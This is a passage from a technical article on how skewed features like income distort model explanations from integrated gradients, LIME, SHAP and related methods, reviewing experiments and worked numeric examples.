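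With several features, the path can affect even the exact attributions. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) defines integrated gradients along any curve between the baseline and the input. Suppose a score is income multiplied by a second feature z, the baseline has an income of 1 and z = 0, and the applicant has an income of 25 and z = 1. A straight path in income attributes 12 to income and 13 to z. A straight path in log income attributes 17.5 to income and 7.5 to z. Both pairs add up to 25, but the ranking of the features changes.

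A sample artefact along the path can therefore distort the explanation of a prediction that it doesn't affect. Suppose the network has also learned to add 0.3 × z to the score for incomes between 15 and 20, because of the two people in that range. This changes neither the applicant's score at 25 nor the baseline's, but it shifts 0.06 of the attribution from income to z on the straight path in income, and 0.03 on the path in log income.

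*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and derived them from a set of axioms. It argues only that these axioms rule out artefacts of the explanation method, not artefacts of the data or the network. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a certain class of methods. But such axioms apply once someone has chosen the model's inputs, so they can't settle whether the integration path should be straight in income or in log income.

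### What experiments have measured

There is little direct evidence on how skew affects counterfactual and gradient explanations. The closest experiments changed the distance measure, the scaling or the training data, but did not vary the skewness of the features.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For five students, they looked for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. With plain squared distances and race restricted to its two valid values, the suggested grade averages ranged from −1.6 to 8.4, although the students' actual averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. When the researchers divided by the standard deviation, the suggestions fell between 2.6 and 3.5. When they used median absolute deviations instead, the counterfactuals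 left all five grade averages unchanged and altered only the exam score and, for two Black students, race. The choice of distance affects the explanation, but five cases can't show which distance suits a long-tailed feature.

When DiCE's tutorial gave age and working hours equal weights on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of using the median absolute deviation, most of the counterfactuals pushed them to their extremes (17 and 90 years, 1 and 99 hours). A long tail should make this worse, because it widens the range and so shrinks ordinary changes on the 0-to-1 scale, but the tutorial did not test that.

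To test the effect of missing training data, Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. They set both to approve 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median change needed for approval was 14 percentile points with the full data and 66 with the reduced data. The difference was smaller for other ages. This controlled experiment shows that a gap in one feature's range can make counterfactuals require much larger changes from the people in that gap. A long tail still contains some data, so its effect could be smaller.

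Koenen and Wright tested gradient explanations on simulated data with known effects. They trained networks on unscaled features, standardised features and features divided by their largest absolute value, then measured how well the attributions correlated with the true effects. Plain gradients did poorly, as expected, because the gradient of a linear effect is the same for every observation while the effect itself varies. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero became less accurate and less stable for non-linear effects when the features weren't centred, and using the feature means as the baseline corrected this. All the continuous features were normally distributed, and the linear scalings didn't change their shape. The results are good evidence for choosing the baseline to match the scaling, but they don't show whether the mean is still a good baseline when a few extreme values pull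 it away from most of the data.

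## Logarithms, ranks and bins as remedies

Much of the trouble described so far arises because a few high earners take up most of the income scale. Analysts often respond by giving the model income in another form, such as its logarithm. The effect on an explanation depends on the explanation method and on whether the analyst also retrains the model.

### Four ways to rewrite income

Taking the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal distances. Going from 1 to 2 times the median income becomes the same step as going from 10 to 20 times, and the skewness in the income example falls from 6.2 to 0. But zero has no logarithm, so zero incomes have to be handled differently. A common fix is log(1 + x), whose effect depends on the unit of x. With a median income of $40,000, adding 1 changes almost nothing if income is measured in dollars, but a skewness of about 1.1 remains if it is measured in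 multiples of the median.

The Yeo-Johnson transformation has an adjustable exponent λ. For values of zero or more, it is

((1 + x)^λ − 1) / λ

which becomes log(1 + x) when λ is 0. A mirrored formula covers negative values. Software usually picks the λ that makes the transformed values look most like a normal distribution. That is about −0.8 for income in multiples of the median, but close to 0 for income in dollars. With λ = −0.8 the new scale has a ceiling of 1.25, so it works rather like a soft cap.

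A rank or quantile transformation replaces each income with the share of training rows at or below it, which spreads people evenly between 0 and 1. Some software then reshapes the ranks into a normal distribution. If income is log-normal, the result is roughly the logarithm of income, shifted and rescaled. A new applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data gets the top rank, however much more she earns.

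The table shows how much of each scale two groups occupy in a sample whose incomes run from 0.04 to 25.

| Form of income | Middle half of people | People above 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 59% |
| Logarithm | 21% | 14% |
| Yeo-Johnson, λ = −0.8 | 34% | 8% |
| Rank | 50% | 1% |

Binning replaces each income with the interval it falls in. Five bins of equal width put about 946 of the 1,000 people in the first bin and about 11 in the top three together, so they keep distinctions among the rich but lose them among everyone else. Five quantile bins hold 200 people each, which keeps distinctions among lower incomes but puts all incomes from 2.3 to 25 in one bin.

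### Why Shapley values can stay the same

Let T be a strictly increasing transformation such as the logarithm. An analyst can rewrite any model f for the new scale without retraining it, by converting each value back before predicting: g(u) = f(T⁻¹(u)). Everyone's prediction stays the same. Interventional Shapley values come from averages over rows that mix the applicant x with a reference row r. If the analyst transforms the reference rows too, then for every set S of present features

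g(T(x) on S, T(r) elsewhere) = f(x on S, r elsewhere)

This holds because T acts on each value separately, so mixing the values before or after the transformation gives the same result. Each average v(S) is therefore unchanged, and so are the Shapley values. Under the lender's score, income gets 0.44 for the applicant who earns 10, whether the model receives dollars, logarithms or ranks.

The argument holds for any transformation that can be undone. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves the matching result for conditional Shapley values. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) has a version for importance across a population, measured by how much of the output's variance each feature accounts for. It also shows that two features which determine each other get equal importance. If a table included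 both income and log income, the two columns would therefore get equal credit, even if the model used only one of them. Interventional Shapley values would give the unused column zero.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a weaker requirement called affine scale invariance. Attributions should not change when someone shifts or rescales a feature, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusts the model to match. Integrated gradients meet this requirement, but their attributions can still change when someone takes the logarithm of a feature, because this bends the straight path the method uses, while changing the unit keeps it straight.

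The identity also fails if the analyst recalculates the reference data on the new scale instead of transforming it. The mean log income is 0, which corresponds to an income of 1, whereas the mean income is 1.65. Software that uses the mean as its reference therefore compares the applicant with a different income after the change. Cluster centres also move, and with two clusters, k-means places them at incomes of 1.2 and 7.3 when run on income but at incomes of 0.45 and 2.2 when run on log income.

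### What changes even without retraining

LIME's output does depend on whether income is on a raw or log scale. With binning turned off, LIME draws values from a normal distribution, which suits log income, so the artificial applicants have realistic incomes and none are negative.

Taking the logarithm fixes the unrealistic draws, but it does not make the surrogate more local. In a table with ten features, the fit for an applicant with an income of 10.2 is now centred at about 1.4, even further from her income than the 2.9 on the original scale. For the lender's score, the true slope per unit of log income is 0.5 for the median applicant and 0 for the applicant at 10.2, but LIME would give them nearly identical slopes of 0.33 and 0.32.

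Converting a feature to ranks has the strongest effect on gradients. Suppose a score rises by 0.04 for every increase in income equal to the median. Its gradient with respect to rank is 0.1 at the median and about 14 at ten times the median. So few people earn around that much that a small increase in rank there corresponds to a large increase in income.

Remedies can also change counterfactuals, but not always in the same way. In the earlier example of a model that rejects incomes between 4 and 12, switching to percentiles reversed the recommendation for an applicant at 6. Switching to logarithms doesn't, because 6 is 1.5 times 4, while 12 is twice 6.

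### Retraining on the new scale

In practice people transform a feature before training. Amoukou and colleagues point out that training on transformed data generally produces a different model, so their invariance result no longer applies.

Taking the logarithm of income hardly changes a tree model, because it keeps the incomes in the same order. The tree that learned from six chance defaults would still isolate the same ten people and give the same predictions and Shapley values. A logarithm therefore doesn't correct for sample artefacts in the tail when the model is a tree.

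Replacing a feature with its logarithm or rank can change a tree's split only by moving the threshold between two neighbouring training values, and this does not happen in all software. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, found that some R packages, such as rpart and randomForest, placed the threshold at the midpoint. Others, including xgboost and ranger at the time, used the lower of the two values, so the split did not depend on the feature's scale. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculated the share of new cases that a misplaced threshold would misclassify. With a split based on 10 rows, this was about 4% for the midpoint and up to 9% for the lower value. With 100 rows, both errors were about a tenth as large.

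The simulations also covered other distributions, including the log-normal. If the analyst knew the true distribution, ranking the values first cut the midpoint's error by up to about half on average. But the original scale did better when the feature had two clusters and the true threshold lay in the gap between them.

Their example with real data uses daily rainfall, which has a long right tail, from 35,000 Australian weather records. The task was to recover the amount above which a day counts as rainy. With 10 observations, the average error was 4.17% on the original scale and 4.09% after ranking. With 100, it was 0.21% and 0.19%. The choice of scale mattered far less than the number of observations, but the threshold lies at the 78th percentile, so the experiment provides little evidence about splits in the extreme tail.

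Linear models change much more. A linear model of log income assumes that each doubling of income has the same effect. The mean log income is 0, so the Shapley value of income becomes β log x, and half of the population gets a negative attribution instead of 69%. High earners also lose most of their leverage.

The log transform is an improvement only if risk follows the logarithm of income. If the score instead rises by β for each additional median income, the best fit on the log scale is 1.65β + 1.65β log x, where x is income as a multiple of the median. The feature is much less skewed on this scale, but the model is worse because it captures only 58% of the variance. An applicant earning 10.2 times the median gets an attribution of 3.8β instead of 8.6β.

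Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns first, and a log or rank transformation changes which patterns are broad. The climb in the lender's score takes up 8% of the original scale, 61% of the log scale and 76% of the rank scale. An accidental dip between incomes of 15 and 25 shrinks from 40% of the original scale to 8% of the log scale and 0.3% of the rank scale. Based on these widths alone, a network should learn the climb sooner and the dip later on the transformed scales.

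### Binning discards information

Binning is irreversible, so the identity for Shapley values no longer holds. Suppose the lender keeps its score but replaces each income with the median of its quartile. An applicant who earns 1.9 times the median has an income attribution of 0.39 on the original scale and 0.14 after binning. At 2.0 times the median, just inside the next bin, the attributions are 0.44 and 0.45. The same raise therefore increases the attribution by 0.05 on the original scale and by 0.31 after binning.

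Equal-width bins can do worse. If five bins cover incomes from 0 to 25 and each is represented by its midpoint, the lowest income after binning is 2.5. This is more than twice the median, the point from which the lender's score is 1, so everyone scores 1. The Shapley value of income is then 0 for every applicant, even though the score depends only on income. Here the damage would be obvious, because the lender would also approve the half of the population it used to refuse.

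Analysts often turn bins into yes-or-no columns, one per bin, and add up the columns' attributions to get a total for the feature. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally not the feature's Shapley value. Each column counts as a separate player in the Shapley game, which changes the calculation for every feature in the model. In their simulation with one categorical and three continuous features, the sum often had the wrong sign. The correct approach treats all of a feature's columns as a single player, present or absent together.

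### A scale fitted to the outcome

A newer idea is to choose the scale according to where the outcome changes. Ye and colleagues divide a feature into quantile bins and map it onto a line from 0 to 1, on which each bin gets a certain width:

s(x) = cₜ₋₁ + wₜ × (x − bₜ₋₁) / (bₜ − bₜ₋₁)

Bin t runs from bₜ₋₁ to bₜ and has width wₜ, and cₜ₋₁ is the combined width of the bins below it. This is called a stretch transformation because it spreads out bins with a large width and shrinks those with a small width. The values keep their order.

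The unsupervised version ignores the outcome and gives all bins the same width. As the number of bins grows, it approaches the empirical distribution function, which is the rank transformation described above. With few bins, it keeps some of the distribution's original shape. With four bins, for example, an income of 10.2 maps to 0.84, whereas its rank is 0.99, because incomes within the top bin are as unevenly spread as before.

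The supervised version estimates how the average outcome varies with the feature and adds up the size of its changes within each bin, Sₜ. It then chooses the widths that minimise

Σₜ Sₜ² / wₜ

with the widths adding up to 1. This sum is a lower bound on the total squared steepness of the outcome along the new scale. The solution makes each width proportional to Sₜ, so that the outcome changes at about the same rate everywhere. If the outcome followed the lender's score exactly, the four quartile bins of income would get widths of about 0.24, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.02. The flat top quarter would almost vanish.

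That is attractive when the changes are real. But if income has no effect on risk, and the six chance defaults cause the only bump in the estimates, the formula would give the top bin the entire width. Ye and colleagues guard against this by estimating the outcome for each row from other rows, smoothing more where data are sparse, and tuning the number of bins. When they added noise to the outcomes, the supervised version still ranked competitively, and it came first at the highest noise level. But those rankings are for whole datasets, and the estimates for people in the tail still draw on the same few neighbours.

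The comparison of nine preprocessing methods mentioned earlier included both versions. It covered 38 datasets, with 100 tuning trials for each combination and 15 random seeds for the final model. The supervised stretch had the best overall score for only three of the five networks, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms all baselines" is too strong. The unsupervised version scored best for one of the other two networks, and piecewise linear encoding, which represents a number by several columns, one per bin, scored best for the other. Yeo-Johnson scored below plain standardisation for all five.

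The gains were mostly modest. ResNet's average accuracy was 81.9% with standardisation and 82.6% with the supervised stretch. On the regression tasks, the stretch did better than standardisation in 14 combinations of dataset and network and worse in 4, with no clear difference in the rest. The experiment measured only prediction, so it did not test whether explanations of the resulting networks were more accurate or more stable. It also did not compare results by the skewness of the features.

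### How binning moves SHAP values in practice

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) did look at explanations in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, a separate study from the one on reference rows. They trained XGBoost models on two sets of 2018 US census data from Virginia. The first model used eight features of 46,144 people to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. The second used 16 features of 25,524 people to predict whether a person has public health insurance.

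In the first set of experiments, age was binned and the model was retrained for each binning. With 5 or 10 bins, age moved up to 20 places in some people's importance rankings. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Coarser bins generally made age look less important.

The income data have only eight features, so the fall of 20 places evidently counts the yes-or-no columns made from the categorical ones. A feature can fall past many such columns while its attribution changes only a little. Age may also have become less important to the model after retraining, because binned age carries less information.

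The second set of experiments was meant to rule that out by keeping the model fixed and changing only the data given to the explainer, although one passage in the paper's formal description says the model was trained on the binned feature. Hwang and colleagues imagine a vendor who wants to hide the model's use of age from an auditor. They searched 300 sets of bin edges for the one that pushed age furthest down the ranking while preserving agreement with the original predictions at least as well as equal-width bins did. The chosen edges usually hid age better than equal-width bins, and the attributions still added up to the original decision for at least 88% of people.

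They also changed the encoding of race. For public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while the explanations still matched the original decisions for 98% of people. They calculated the total for race by summing the attributions of its columns, a practice Amoukou and colleagues warn against, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, though such a large merger probably had some effect.

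These experiments don't measure the effect of skew, because they changed the bins and not the distribution of age. But the vendor is also free to choose the bins for income.

### Is the change larger than the noise?

An explanation can also change because the explainer samples at random. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, samples the sets of present features, and LIME samples its perturbed points, so both give slightly different numbers each time they run. The noise floor is how much an explanation moves when someone reruns the same explainer, changing only the random seed.

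Patel used this noise floor to judge the effect of binning. He trained a random forest on the UCI Adult census data. Without retraining it, he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time, with LIME's own binning switched off. The table gives the median change in the attribution of age as a multiple of each method's noise floor.

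| Bins for age | SHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, quantile | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP exceeded its floor in all six conditions and LIME in two. The multiple of 59 is large because SHAP's floor is tiny, and the median change behind it is about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. Patel describes the floor in terms of the sampled feature sets, so it may not cover the possibly larger effect of drawing a different set of 40 reference rows.

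Binning could still have affected LIME despite the low multiples. Patel compared the binned and original versions under the same random seed, whereas the floor compares different seeds. A multiple of 0.1 therefore means that the effect was small compared with the variation between runs, and too small to see by comparing two ordinary LIME explanations.

Binning hardly changed the order of the features. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel kept each categorical feature in one column and did not retrain the forest, which may explain the apparent conflict with Hwang and colleagues. When he trained a second forest on ages in five quantile bins, the typical change in SHAP's attribution was about twice as large as with the original forest.

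Patel acknowledges that the experiment can't separate a change in the explanation from a change in the forest's input. Binning acts on one value at a time, so the mixing argument above applies again. Explaining the frozen forest with a binning step in front of it gives the same SHAP values as explaining the forest itself for a person with the binned age, against reference rows with binned ages. With three equal-width bins, everyone younger than about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old, and the SHAP values may correctly describe what the forest does with a person of that age.

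Changes in the prediction account for part of the movement in attributions. SHAP's attribution to age tended to change more for people whose predicted probability changed more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. The correlations were weak for LIME, and Patel's data fit three possible explanations. LIME slopes, unlike Shapley values, don't have to add up to the prediction. LIME also samples ages on the original scale and fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them away. Finally, noise in LIME may hide an effect similar in size to SHAP's.

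He studied one feature in one dataset with one kind of model, and never varied skew. The closest thing to a long tail is the top bin of the three-quantile condition, which covers ages 44 to 90 and assigns everyone in it an age of 67. Income would give more extreme cases, but the multiples in the table can't be used to estimate how much more extreme.

### Choosing a scale

For a linear model or a neural network, a logarithm is worth trying whenever it is more natural to compare a feature's values by ratio than by difference, as is often the case for money and blood concentrations. Any benefit comes from a better fit, which the analyst can check on new data. Taking logarithms makes little difference to a boosted tree.

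The main drawback of a log transform is that people can misread the slopes. A LIME coefficient of 0.32 on log income means that doubling the income adds about 0.22 to the score and a 10% raise adds about 0.03. A reader who takes 0.32 as the effect of adding one median income will be badly wrong for most applicants. Shapley values avoid this problem because they are in the units of the model's output.

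For unbinned LIME, explaining the model on the log scale and converting the slope afterwards is better than putting the logarithm inside the model and running the explainer on plain income. On plain income, LIME again draws unrealistic values, 22% of which are negative and so have no logarithm. Interventional Shapley values are the same either way.

A lender could also abuse the freedom to choose bins by computing explanations with several sets and publishing the one in which income, or age, matters least. Switching between dollars, logarithms and ranks would not change interventional Shapley values, provided the model stayed fixed and the reference data were transformed consistently. This is a good reason to prefer reversible transformations to bins, although retraining the model on each scale would again give the lender more options. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data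 engineering as well as the model. For a skewed feature, that would mean giving the auditor the original values and the code that transformed them, since the original values can't be recovered from bins.

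## Explanation methods that follow the density of the data

A logarithm spreads out the crowded part of the income scale, but LIME still samples each feature separately, and computing Shapley values still combines feature values from two people. Other methods change the rows instead of the scale, querying the model only at real rows or at artificial rows that resemble them, because the model's outputs elsewhere mostly show how it extrapolates.

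Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, trace many errors in Shapley values to unrealistic rows. They trained a classifier to recognise such rows in data on hourly bicycle rentals and on the incomes of US adults. It flagged 54% of the mixed rows that interventional Shapley values use in the bicycle data, and 45% in the income data. When absent values were drawn uniformly from each feature's range, it flagged 87% and 90%. These rates reflect relationships between features as well as thin tails, so they don't measure the effect of skew alone.

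### Surrogates fitted to more realistic points

For the person who earns 25 times the median, LIME's nearest perturbed points were about seven standard deviations away. LEMON, a variant of LIME, avoids this by drawing its points directly from the neighbourhood that the surrogate should describe, so it has as many points around an income of 25 as around the median. For the lender's score, it would find a slope of 0 at 25 and, in a narrow enough neighbourhood, 0.5 at the median. But LEMON does not account for how many people in the data fall within that neighbourhood, so its points around 25 describe a part of the model that is based on only one person.

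CHILLI builds its perturbed points from the training data near the case, so that combinations of values stay plausible. This avoids negative incomes and makes a very high income unlikely to appear with a very low credit limit. However, it has almost no training rows to build from around 25.

No single kernel width suits both ordinary and very high earners, so MASALA groups the data into regions where the model's output is roughly linear and fits the surrogate within the applicant's region. Ideally, the lender's score would give two regions, with about 756 of 1,000 people below an income of 2 and 244 above it. The surrogates would then have the correct slopes of 0.5 and 0. But if the model has learned an accidental step at 10.2, the ten people above it can form a region too.

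Drawing points that match the data does not help everyone. Suppose a surrogate approximates the lender's score without distance weights. An analyst can gradually move the surrogate's sample from a uniform distribution to the distribution of the data by drawing a random rank, finding the income at that rank, and averaging that income with an evenly spread value between 0 and 25.

| Perturbed incomes | Slope of the surrogate |
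|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 25 | 0.009 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.023 |
| Distributed like real incomes | 0.098 |

The true slope is 0.5 at the median and 0 at an income of 10. More realistic sampling therefore improves the explanation for the median applicant but worsens it for the high earner, because nearly all the points now come from people who earn far less than she does. A method needs to use realistic points that are also close to the applicant being explained.

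*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) describes several methods that use no artificial points. DLIME divides the training rows into clusters and fits a linear model to the cluster around the applicant. MAPLE weights existing rows by their relevance to the case. SLISE fits a sparse linear model, one that uses few features, to a subset of the rows. It looks for the model that fits as many rows as possible within a set tolerance while reproducing the applicant's own prediction exactly.

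This rule works well for the lender's score. With a tolerance of 0.05, an almost flat line through the applicant at 10 fits more than 250 of the 1,000 people, and no steeper line fits as many. For the median applicant, a line with a slope close to 0.5 fits more than 750.

SLISE works less well for an accidental step. In an earlier example, a tree predicted a 60% risk above an income of 10.2 and a 30% risk below it. For an applicant who earns 12, a flat line fits only the ten or so people above the step. A line that rises by about 3 percentage points for each additional median income passes through her prediction and also fits nearly 900 people with incomes below 3.4. SLISE would choose the second line, even though few of the real rows it fits are near hers, the line misses everyone between 3.4 and 10.2, and the model's output is flat around her.

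### Comparing people with their neighbours

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but gives more weight to reference rows that are close to the applicant:

v(S) = Σᵣ wᵣ f(x on S, r elsewhere) / Σᵣ wᵣ

wᵣ = exp(−D(x, r)² / σ²)

The distance D uses only the absent features, whose values come from row r. The parameter σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the weighted average prediction for people like her. The attributions approach ordinary SHAP values as σ grows, but they approach zero as it shrinks because the method ends up comparing the applicant with herself.

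An artificial model with two features illustrates the difference. Its output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. When x₂ = 2, the output is 8 for positive x₁ and −4 otherwise. The Shapley value of x₁ is then +3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative one. LIME's attribution was also constant on each side of zero, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP gave x₁ less importance the further x₁ was from zero.

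The constant value is correct, since a case at 3 differs from the average case just as much as one at 0.1. It is unhelpful only to someone who wants to know whether a modest change would matter. A straight line fitted near the case shows this more directly, but in this example it gave misleading attributions when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0.

For the lender's score, a neighbourhood width of half a standard deviation changes the attribution of income from 0.44 to 0 for the applicant who earns 10.2, because everyone near her also scores 1. The median applicant's attribution changes from −0.06 to about +0.06, because she is no longer compared with the high earners. Neighbourhood SHAP therefore stops a few extreme rows from influencing ordinary people's attributions.

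The drawback of these methods is that extreme cases have few neighbors. About 770 of 1,000 people have an income within one width of the median, but only about six have an income within one width of 10.2. The person with an income of 25 usually has nobody else within one width.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge that small neighbourhoods make attributions more variable where data are sparse, and they suggest adapting the width to each case. For example, the width could be set so that the nearest quarter of the rows receives no more than 75% of the total weight. At an income of 10.2, the nearest quarter consists of practically everyone who earns more than about twice the median, and the rule requires a width of nearly 5 median incomes. The attribution of income is then roughly 0.13, which is between the local and global values. They also recommend plotting the attributions over a range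 of widths, which takes little computation because the model's outputs stay the same and only the weights change.

In one example, from data on daily bicycle rentals, ordinary SHAP gave a warm day's temperature a positive attribution, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one. This agreed with the data, in which temperature and rentals had a correlation of +0.47 overall but −0.08 among days with similar temperatures. In data on Boston house prices, the share of lower-status residents had a correlation of −0.76 with price overall but +0.15 among similar neighbourhoods, and its attribution also changed sign.

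Both reversals are plausible, but the local correlations are weak. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.08 from chance takes about 600 observations, and distinguishing one of +0.15 takes about 170. The two datasets have only 731 and 506 rows in total, so the subsets used to calculate the local correlations were probably too small, and the changes of sign may be specific to the sample.

There was stronger evidence that the method describes the model well near the case. For an XGBoost model on four datasets, explanations from narrow neighbourhoods predicted the model's nearby outputs significantly better than those from wide ones, though the gain was smaller with many features. Classifiers were also worse at telling the mixed rows from real data when the reference rows came from nearby. A test on criminal records used a model that relied on race for realistic rows and on an irrelevant column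 for unrealistic ones, which is a known way to deceive SHAP. Neighbourhood SHAP was less affected, although the test covered only ten people. None of these tests varied the skewness of a feature.

### Filling in values that fit

Conditional Shapley values, the alternative to interventional ones, define v(S) as the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values on the present features:

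v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Hardly anyone shares those values exactly, so a method has to estimate this average. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) compares several ways to estimate it.

The Gaussian method assumes all features are jointly normal and draws the absent ones from their conditional distribution given the others. The copula method first converts each feature to a normal distribution by rank, draws the absent values on that scale, and converts them back. The conversion handles skew in individual features, but the method still assumes the converted features are jointly normal.

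The empirical method does not make this assumption. It gives more weight to training rows that are closer to the applicant on the present features, with distance measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. It then combines the applicant's values for the present features with each of the highest-weighted rows' values for the absent features, and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs. Neighbourhood SHAP instead measures closeness on the absent features.

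The earlier example of income and credit limit shows why the Gaussian method works poorly with skewed features. Suppose both have a median of 1 and their logarithms are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, so that the copula method's assumption holds exactly.

| Applicant's income | True middle 95% of credit limits | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 2.3 | −1.1 to 3.3 |
| 10.2 | 3.4 to 19 | 6.7 to 11.1 |

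The Gaussian method spreads the limits too widely for the median applicant, making about 17% of them negative, and too narrowly for the high earner. Its average is almost right in both cases, so the explanation of a linear model, which depends only on the average, would barely be affected. For a model with a threshold at a limit of 5, the wrong spread would noticeably change the high earner's explanation.

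Aas and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In one set of experiments, three features followed a heavy-tailed distribution with adjustable skewness. They trained on 2,000 rows at a time and explained 1,000 predictions in total. All the new methods were more accurate than the original KernelSHAP, which assumes independent features. In the linear model, the errors of the Gaussian and copula methods fell as skewness increased. These two methods also seemed preferable in a model built from step functions when skewness was high.

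The coefficient changes the correlations between features as well as their skewness, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of skew. The published settings imply that skewness rose only from about 1.1 to 1.9, while the correlation between any two features rose from about 0.19 to 0.96. Most of the change was therefore in the correlation. The income example, with a skewness of 6.2, lies far outside the tested range.

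Another simulation used ten skewed features and an XGBoost model. The combined methods in the table use the empirical approach when at most three features are present and a distributional assumption for larger sets, where close neighbours are hard to find.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
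| Empirical and copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian | 0.199 |

The copula method did worse than the Gaussian one, even though it accounts for skew in each feature. Correcting the shape of individual features is evidently not enough when their joint distribution differs in form from the assumed one. The comparison with KernelSHAP is less decisive than it looks because the target was the conditional Shapley value. A method that estimates interventional values would score badly against that target even if its estimates were perfect.

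The team then explained an XGBoost model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 skewed, heavy-tailed features of customers' bank transactions. The training data had 12,696 customers. KernelSHAP and the combined method gave very similar attributions for two features that were almost independent of the others, but very different attributions for two that were closely related to others, including the highest balance in the checking account. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most under one method lowered it the most under the other.

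The bank data can't show which method was right because the true attributions are unknown. But the data suggest that the disagreement came mainly from dependence between features, since the features on which the methods agreed also had long tails.

The empirical method has the same weakness in the tail as Neighbourhood SHAP. Aas and colleagues often used a fixed width of 0.1. With that width, and income as the only present feature, a sample of 1,000 has about 170 people within one width of the median but only one within one width of an income of 10.2. They describe the choice of width as a trade-off, because a small width gives low bias but high variance. Choosing the width for each case by a statistical criterion is possible but slow.

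### Attributing from the density itself

DFAX, the method that Li and Ting propose, never queries the model on a new row. It takes the existing rows and the classes that the model predicted for them, and calculates one score for each feature:

score = density of the applicant's value among rows with her predicted class − density of that value among all other rows

Both densities are kernel density estimates, which are smoothed histograms. The score is high if the applicant's value is common among people who got the same decision and rare among the rest.

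Li and Ting argue that a valid attribution must be based on the distribution of the data, which rules out methods that build their explanations from synthetic rows. Standard LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this criterion, while DLIME, MAPLE and SLISE meet it.

The comparison of the methods covered ten datasets of tables, text and images, with 100 predictions explained in each. A deletion score measures how much of the predicted probability remains as the most important features are replaced with random values, so lower is better. An insertion score measures the predicted probability as the features are added back in order of importance, so higher is better.

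| Method | Average deletion score | Average insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SLISE | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MAPLE | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | 0.58 |

DFAX has a clear lead, but the comparison did not include standard LIME, so the results can't be used to judge that method. The lead was also much smaller on the bankruptcy data, whose financial features are probably the most skewed in the collection. DFAX scored 0.59 and 0.66 there, against 0.63 and 0.62 for a random ranking. The replacement values came from a standard normal distribution, which produces the same unrealistic values for skewed features as LIME does.

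The formula can give very low scores in the tail. Suppose the lender approves everyone who earns at least the median. With a narrow kernel, an approved applicant who earns 1.5 has an income score of about 0.49. One who earns 10.2 has a score of about 0.005, although her income is much further above the threshold. Nobody with such an income was refused, but few people earn that much, so the density is low among both approved and refused applicants.

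A wide enough kernel can reverse this. On four of the ten datasets, the best-performing width was about seven standard deviations or more. A kernel that wide mainly compares how far the applicant's value lies from the values in each group, and no longer measures local density. At a width of seven standard deviations, the score at 10.2 rises to about 0.06, while the score at 1.5 becomes slightly negative. The negative score marks that income as a reason against approval, even though the applicant was approved because of it. This happens because the few very high earners among the approved applicants make that group look distant from someone who earns 1.5.

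### Explaining by region

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, object to LIME and Shapley values for a different reason. They show that both can assign importance to features that play no part in a prediction, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. In one of their examples, a model uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is at most zero, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For a case with a negative x₆, the model ignores x₃, but x₃ still gets a Shapley value of

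½ × P(x₆ > 0) × a₃ × (x₃ − average x₃)

where a₃ is its coefficient. The reason is that x₆ is absent half of the time when x₃ arrives, so the calculation includes reference rows with a positive x₆, for which x₃ does matter. If x₃ is a skewed feature such as income, an extreme value makes this irrelevant attribution large.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, defines importance by how much worse predictions become without a feature:

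1. Train a model with all the features, and another model without each feature in turn.
2. For every row, calculate how much more accurate the full model is than each reduced one.
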